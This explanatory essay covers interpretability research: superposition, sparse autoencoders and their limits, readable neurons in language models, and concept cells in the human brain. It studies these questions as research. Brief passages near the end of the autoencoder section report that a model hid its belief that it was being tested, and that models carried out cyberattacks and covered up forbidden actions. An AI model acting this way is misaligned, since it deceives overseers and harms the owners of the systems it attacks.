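The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the products. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values. Nelson Elhage and colleagues observed this arrangement in small networks they trained in 2022, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi,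 Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses it.

The features interfere with each other when they occur together. If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, each reads as only 0.5. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and the activity is the same as when no feature is present, so no method could recover them. This interference is tolerable if the features are rare. When each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. When each is active on 30% of inputs, that share rises to about a third.

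Larger layers have far more room for features. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1. But small overlaps add up when many features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, a single fixed linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A method that searches for a sparse explanation of each input can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

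### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. In the earlier example of rotated neurons for colour and shape, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions stay at right angles, so they don't interfere.

Training can also put two features on one neuron when there are neurons to spare. Shi and colleagues report that in small networks, random starting weights initially favored the same neuron for several features, and a sparsity penalty or noise then kept them there. So polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. That takes evidence that the features' directions overlap and that more features can be read back than there are dimensions. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the evidence from one classic case, arguing that superposition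 was the wrong explanation for the image model InceptionV1.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE studies one layer of a trained model at a time:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activity, x, for each token.
2. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result and applies a ReLU. This produces a list of values z₁, z₂ and so on, commonly 16 to 64 times as long as x.
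3. The decoder holds a dictionary with one direction, d, for each value in the list. It rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity.
5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and write a description of what they have in common.

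The penalty makes the code sparse but also shrinks the values that remain. If an entry's true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the total is smallest when the value is 0.9. A top-k SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly to earlier work on sparse coding, including Olshausen and Field's 1996 model of natural images. SAEs inherit the weighted sum, the overcomplete dictionary and the balance between accuracy and sparseness from that work, but they encode a network's activations instead of pixels. An SAE's encoder also computes the whole code in one pass, whereas the 1996 program searched for the best coefficients for each image.

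In the triangle, when A and B are both active, a one-pass encoder that reads along the three directions outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds only half the activity. A search would find 1, 1 and 0, which rebuild all of it. No choice of weights and biases lets a one-pass encoder give the right values whether zero, one or two features are active. But it is fast enough to process billions of tokens, while a search would have to run again for each one.

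### Early evidence

The idea that people find sparse codes easier to read is older than SAEs, and it was supported by tests on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language program. In a word intrusion task, people see several words that score highly on one dimension, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the extra word. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews two such tests. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues found that precision rose from 46% with a standard dense method to 92% with a sparse one. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues found that converting existing embeddings to a sparse code raised accuracy from 57% to 71%.

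Murphy's sparse and dense codes predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but the sparse code was much easier to read.

The best-known early result with SAEs came in 2023 from a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken. The team studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, and extracted more than 4,000 features from those neurons, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A human rater who didn't know which were which scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. Forcing a feature to be active also changed the model's output in the expected way. For example, activating the Arabic script feature made the model write Arabic text.

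The ratings only measured how easily a person could describe when an entry was active. The steering experiments showed that some directions in the dictionary also affected what the model did. By 2024 researchers had applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, with dictionaries of up to tens of millions of entries.

### When could sparse coding find the true features?

Klindt and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why the method might work (revised version published as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They assume that data such as images arise from many hidden variables, only a few of which are active at a time. One variable might be whether the image contains an elephant.

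Klindt's team starts from a theorem that, under certain conditions, the activity of a network trained to classify is a linear function of the hidden variables, so each variable always changes the activity along the same direction. They illustrated this with an image network. Its activity for a picture of an elephant, added to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, was close to its activity for a picture of both. This held across about ten such examples.

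Next comes compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has components. If a layer has M dimensions and at most K of N variables are active at once, recovery is possible with high probability when M is larger than some constant times

K log(N/K)

With the constant set to 1, a layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold a million features if no more than about 550 were active on any input. The true limit depends on the constant, but sparseness matters because, under this formula, a layer can hold a very large number of features as long as few are active at once.

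Nobody has a list of the true variables to check the recovered code against, so Klindt's team would measure how easily people can interpret the code. This assumes that the true variables are easier to understand than mixtures of them.

The steps don't fit together perfectly. The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible error and that the layer has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Superposition means having fewer dimensions than variables, so, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem excludes the case that compressed sensing is meant to solve. The recovery formula also assumes that the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them. Finally, a plain sum loses some information, since adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total whichever shape is blue.

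The assumption that the extracted features are interpretable is the hardest to check. The fly's Kenyon cells show that a working circuit can use units with no simple description, and a language model might also compute with variables that people have no words for. Readability can also depend on context. In the set "apple, orange, android", the word that doesn't belong is "android" if the topic is fruit, but "orange" if the topic is operating systems.

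An SAE may not recover the code even if the layer meets all the conditions for recovery. Charles O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that the one-pass encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and found that a more powerful encoder recovered more of the code. Klindt's team suggests that this weakness may help explain why different SAEs often give conflicting results.

### Incomplete and unstable dictionaries

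Researchers can measure what an SAE misses by replacing the model's activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, even with the best SAEs of the time. This was a rough extrapolation, but OpenAI gave a similar figure, about a tenth, for an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Researchers need SAEs at several layers to follow a computation through a model, and the errors can build up.

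Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work, largely agreed with Bushnaq about how to measure the loss, but replied that quality depends on how well people can explain the entries as well as on reconstruction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that converting the loss into computing power is difficult, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Both replies are reasonable if the aim is to find some features, but they help less with giving a complete account of the model, because the missing part could contain whatever a researcher is looking for.

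The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contained some new features and some finer versions of features in the smaller ones. When they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, entries in the first often broke down into several others. An entry for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of basic parts.

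Changing only an SAE's random starting weights also changes many of the features it learns. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. The features can still be meaningful, just as a map that divides a country by climate and one that divides it by language can both be accurate. But if the model computes with a particular set of units, two SAEs that divide the same activity differently can't both match those units.

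An imperfect dictionary would be good enough for many practical purposes, so in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. It was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

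This comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it could be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

### How well does a partly random dictionary score?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. This is a hard test, because about 102 dimensions are needed according to the formula above, with a natural logarithm and a constant of 1. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparseness, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction.

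When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an SAE could reconstruct activity fairly well while missing the rare features that a safety researcher might care about most.

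The team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they trained others in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version the dictionary's directions never changed, in another the encoder's weights never changed, and in a third each dictionary direction could move by at most 37 degrees from its starting point. The comparison SAEs came close to the fully trained ones:

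| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour precisely | 0.72 | 0.73 |

All of these SAEs were partly trained. Even with a fixed dictionary, the encoder can learn to switch each entry on for a recognizable kind of text, which makes a good interpretability score less surprising. But the 37-degree limit is tight. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to any given feature is typically about 85 degrees away. If it moved the full 37 degrees toward the feature, it would still be nearly 50 degrees off. Such a dictionary can therefore contain few close matches to the model's true features, if there are any, yet it still passes the usual tests.

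Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This undermines arguments that a dictionary must be right because people can describe its entries. It doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and the top-k design's success on one set of artificial data counts in the method's favour.

### Where SAEs stand at the end of 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as "a valuable tool", and Shi and colleagues find that SAEs and related methods have been useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings. In these cases, researchers can use the dictionary to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the original model's activity.

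SAEs also face more competition from other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text takes the place of the sparse code. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other techniques. The method shares a weakness with SAEs, in that its training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a simpler approach,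 using single neurons, can steer a model about as well as trained methods.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to take models apart completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with regular tests of whether its methods helped. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

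Part of the reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. These reasons could lead a team to change course even if its dictionaries worked well, so the change is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real features than the experimental results are.

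### What the visual cortex can vouch for

SAE researchers took from neuroscience a method that works on any data made of sparse parts. Sparse coding of images produced units like those in V1, but this doesn't show that sparse coding of a language model's activity will produce the units that the model uses.

Olshausen and Field could check their program's patterns against independent recordings from real cells. But an SAE learns from the same activity it is supposed to explain, and there is no separate record of the model's features to compare it with. Even in V1, the match didn't establish which objective the cortex follows. If an SAE trained on an image network found edge detectors, the most likely explanation would be that natural images are full of edges.

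Studying sparse codes in language models is a more direct test of readability than looking for resemblances to the brain. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that some decoder can detect the feature in the model's activity. The strongest is that an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts how the model will respond to changes that were not used to build the explanation.

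## Can single artificial neurons be read directly?

A model certainly computes with its own neurons, while nobody knows whether it computes with the entries in an SAE's dictionary. Early interpretability research studied neurons directly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth studying seriously. They traced how curve detectors in an image network combined into a circle detector, and how detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combined into a dog-head detector.

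Some neurons didn't fit this pattern. The best-known exception, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an SAE study of a one-layer language model, described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. On the study's 14-point interpretability scale, the median SAE feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

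In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata later said that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fired on every text that mentioned the concept in its explanation, and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

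These results came from a tiny model and an old one, but they helped persuade most of the field to work with learned features instead of neurons. After that, researchers who traced computations through language models rarely included neurons, even as a baseline.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together produce a particular behaviour. They looked for the circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, so that "The parents" is followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". In some sentences, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

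A good circuit has to pass two tests. The model should still prefer the right verb when researchers fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activity, and it should lose that preference when they fix the neurons inside the circuit instead. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in the model, came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller for the same performance.

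One of the two reasons earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs was that they used the outputs of the MLP blocks, which are weighted sums over all the hidden neurons, instead of the hidden neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages distinct roles during training for individual neurons but not for the individual numbers in the block's output. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

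The remaining gap came from the method for estimating how much each neuron matters. The standard method averages gradients over a series of intermediate activity levels, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora's team instead replaced each nonlinearity with a linear approximation fitted to the input, so they needed only one backward pass. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model, not the approximation.

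A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can describe, so the team looked at what the neurons represented when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including ones for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

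These interventions show that some neurons have roles a person can state and check. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers excluded more than 90% of the influential neurons when they chose the 23. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Were the famous examples misread?

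Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an informal essay in October 2026, arguing that the field had misunderstood its own classic cases. One was the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

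Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons when they run short of them, so the smallest versions should have been the least readable.

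The other case was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, which introduced many researchers to superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons that later layers could read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. This removes a famous example of superposition, but the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 still show that it can occur.

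For language models, the essay gives an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The output of a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately:

| What the audits found | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

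A neuron that has one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative therefore counts as two clean poles. This is reasonable for explaining a language model, since the sign shows which function is active, but it makes the figure awkward to compare with brains, where firing rates can't go below zero.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated triggers, without knowing that one had developed from the other.

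The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on text about the ship, but its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the automated tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Counting only strong activations in a few smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

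The models, the tools and the standard for a clean neuron all changed between the 1.7% and 90% estimates, so the rise doesn't measure how much cleaner models have become. The retrained image networks are better evidence, because Cammarata could compare two versions of the same design.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token to a few of its many experts. The researchers began with the weak activations that complicate any count of a neuron's functions. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in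 the top or bottom 3% of their range.

This partly answers a 2023 warning from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. Their rater therefore scored samples from across the whole range of activations. But if a model barely uses a neuron's weak activations, they matter less when judging whether the neuron has a single meaning. The answer is only partial because a small rise in average loss can hide a larger rise on particular tasks.

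Next, the team traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations that worked in the same way. For most neurons, one group accounted for all or nearly all of their influence. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a second, rare role involving tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

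- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- A language model wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of this text drove neurons harder than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

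The 95% comes from the least demanding test. Random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a given neuron, so a vague description may be enough to tell them apart. The description "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. SAEs with partly random dictionaries also scored well on automated tests of this kind. The second test is harder because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

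Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture. They don't conclude that every neuron has only one meaning, and they found some that were genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can also be judged by its effect on the model's output. Each MLP neuron multiplies a fixed set of outgoing weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The neuron therefore pushes the stream along the same line, forwards or backwards, whatever makes it fire.

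Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The existing automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, didn't mention John.

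They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread more widely. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is consistent with the low ratings of 2023 because the two measure different things. The John neuron responds to unrelated inputs but has a single effect. This makes it easy to interpret when someone wants to explain why the model wrote "John", but it would be a poor detector of questions about cracking passwords, because discussions of the Bible would also activate it.

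Reading single neurons has also had mixed results in safety work. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text. Single neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

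### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of conventional models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

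| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't count against the claim that each neuron has one job, but they show that the model would still be far from readable if the claim were true. Someone with a perfect description of every neuron would still have to consider 286,000 of them to understand a single token. Arora's circuit has only 200 neurons, but it only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, whereas this study required the model to keep predicting everything almost as well as before.

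Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept (320 of 4,096 in each layer's chosen experts) also leaves out an unpruned shared expert that runs on every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough.

Neurons inside an expert may also look more selective because the router limits what they receive. If an expert gets mostly legal text, one of its neurons can look like a detector for a single legal term, even though it might respond to other kinds of text too. In two expert models, the study grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the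 token is. The study hasn't yet checked that model or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### What counts as one job?

Much of the disagreement about clean neurons comes from the word "monosemantic", which can mean that a neuron responds to one kind of input, that it has one kind of effect, or that a single mechanism inside the network links the input to the effect. The John neuron meets the second standard but not the first. Tigges's team chose something close to the third because whether a neuron looks monosemantic can depend on what an observer treats as a single concept. Cammarata gives the example of related idioms in two languages, which one observer might count as one concept and another as two.

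Relatedness is an unreliable criterion when the person judging it already knows what the neuron does, because people easily find connections after the fact. For example, "do it yourself" looks close to "iy" only to someone who has heard how the neuron developed. A description that predicts new activations, or the effect of an intervention, leaves less room for such after-the-fact connections.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a good explanation should predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. The author suggests testing neurons on random words, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post contains no experiments, but Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations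 of neurons changed with the dataset. This is especially important to safety researchers, who most want to understand a model when it is doing something unusual.

Some researchers still regard neurons as the wrong units. Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. They also raise a problem that would remain even if the units were perfectly readable. Layers communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are units writing to it, so some connections between units are accidental. Two units can therefore appear strongly linked in the weights even if they never work together.

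Both sides could be partly right if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, because the need to compress is much greater in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. An SAE trained on the residual stream could then be solving a real problem even if the neurons that write to the stream were mostly readable.

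### Backpropagation and messy neurons

All the networks in this dispute were trained with backpropagation, so if even a large minority of their neurons are readable, backpropagation doesn't inevitably produce unreadable ones. The two versions of InceptionV1 are the most direct evidence, because changing the architecture while keeping backpropagation took the last layer from almost unreadable to almost fully readable. But none of these studies compared backpropagation with another learning rule, so they can't show whether a more brain-like rule would produce more or fewer readable neurons.

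Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had located the cause of messy neurons elsewhere, in what language models learn to minimize. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text contains four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off:

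| The neuron fires for | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |

The neuron that represents two features gives the lower loss, although a model with only one neuron has no overlapping directions and so no superposition. Bricken's team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret. They concluded that changing a language model's architecture could not make all of its neurons monosemantic.

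Sharing helps in this example only because there are too few neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss could fall to almost zero without sharing. The example also treats every pairing as equally good. If A and B tended to come before the same words, a neuron that fired for both would give a lower loss than one that fired for A and C, and it would have one broad role instead of two unrelated ones. Cammarata's smaller image networks, with their general car neurons, fit this second case. In both cases, the benefit of sharing depends on the loss and the number of neurons, so a brain-like learning rule that minimized the same loss would also favor sharing.

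## Are biological neurons easier to read than artificial ones?

The most readable biological neurons on record come from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control the seizures, surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where they start. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use these implants to record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for remembering facts and events. The patients are awake, so they can look at pictures and report what they see.

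### Concept cells

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that responded to particular people and places. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Some also responded to written names, and later experiments found responses to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name, written or spoken. Another neuron did the same for Saddam Hussein. A photograph, a written name and a spoken name have almost nothing in common physically, so the response seems to depend on who the person is. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

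Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe are the closest thing anyone has found to Barlow's cardinal cells. By contrast, neurons in the visual areas that send input to the medial temporal lobe have graded responses to many pictures. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) draw this contrast explicitly in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*.

Science writers soon linked concept cells to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron from the 1960s that responds to one familiar person and nothing else. Quian Quiroga doesn't believe concept cells fit that original definition, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*, and some of the recorded neurons clearly don't. The Aniston neuron also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt (*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*). The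 Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* lists a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but no other landmarks, and one that responded to a spider and a snake but no other animals.

Researchers have to decide whether "spider and snake" is one concept or two. They face the same problem with the language-model neuron for the *Titanic*, which also responds weakly to steam engines.

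### What 80 pictures can't rule out

In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that a concept cell responds to far more things than an experimenter has time to show. A simplified calculation makes their point. Suppose a patient can recognize 20,000 people, places and objects, and the researchers show 80 of them, chosen at random:

| Things the cell responds to, out of 20,000 | Chance that exactly one of them is among the 80 |
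|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 400 | 32% |

Experimenters would almost never find a true grandmother cell, because they would have to guess the one thing it responds to. If the four kinds of cell in the table were equally common, fewer than one in 100 of the cells that responded to exactly one picture would be grandmother cells, though the rest would look equally selective.

Experimenters don't choose pictures at random, and they probably find responsive cells more often with familiar faces than they would with random objects. The calculation also doesn't account for whether a cell's triggers are related. A neuron with 100 triggers would still be easy to describe if all of them came from one television series.

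The choice of images is a problem as well as the number, because people who pick the images themselves may miss what a neuron responds to best. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* describes a method by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce that connects a neuron to an image generator in real time, so that the neuron's responses shape the next test image.

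A list of the pictures that excite a neuron may also miss what suppresses it, which for some cells is half of what they signal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports cells that use their whole range of firing rates, from the highest for a preferred feature to the lowest for an "anti-preferred" one. The two features resemble the two poles that Cammarata counted separately in language-model neurons.

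The features a biological neuron encodes can change while a picture is still on the screen. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* tracks neurons in a late visual area in 20-millisecond windows over the first 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, and reports that their code switches. For comparison, it uses units from AlexNet, an artificial image network, each of which encodes one fixed combination of features.

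Not all hippocampal neurons respond like the Aniston cell. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* covers 721 neurons in 24 people who performed a memory task. Information about five categories of picture was spread across many of the neurons, and each contributed only during short periods. This is consistent with the earlier recordings, since a cell that responds to one particular dog would also carry some information about whether a picture shows an animal. But someone who started with these neurons instead of the Aniston cell probably wouldn't have called the hippocampus easy to read.

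### Neurons that mix on purpose

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and control, respond to combinations of things that matter for a task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 analysis by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues of monkeys performing a memory task. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) describes how the monkey saw two pictures in succession and then waited one second. In one version of the task, it then had to look at the same pictures in the right order. A neuron with mixed selectivity might fire for a given picture only if that picture came second.

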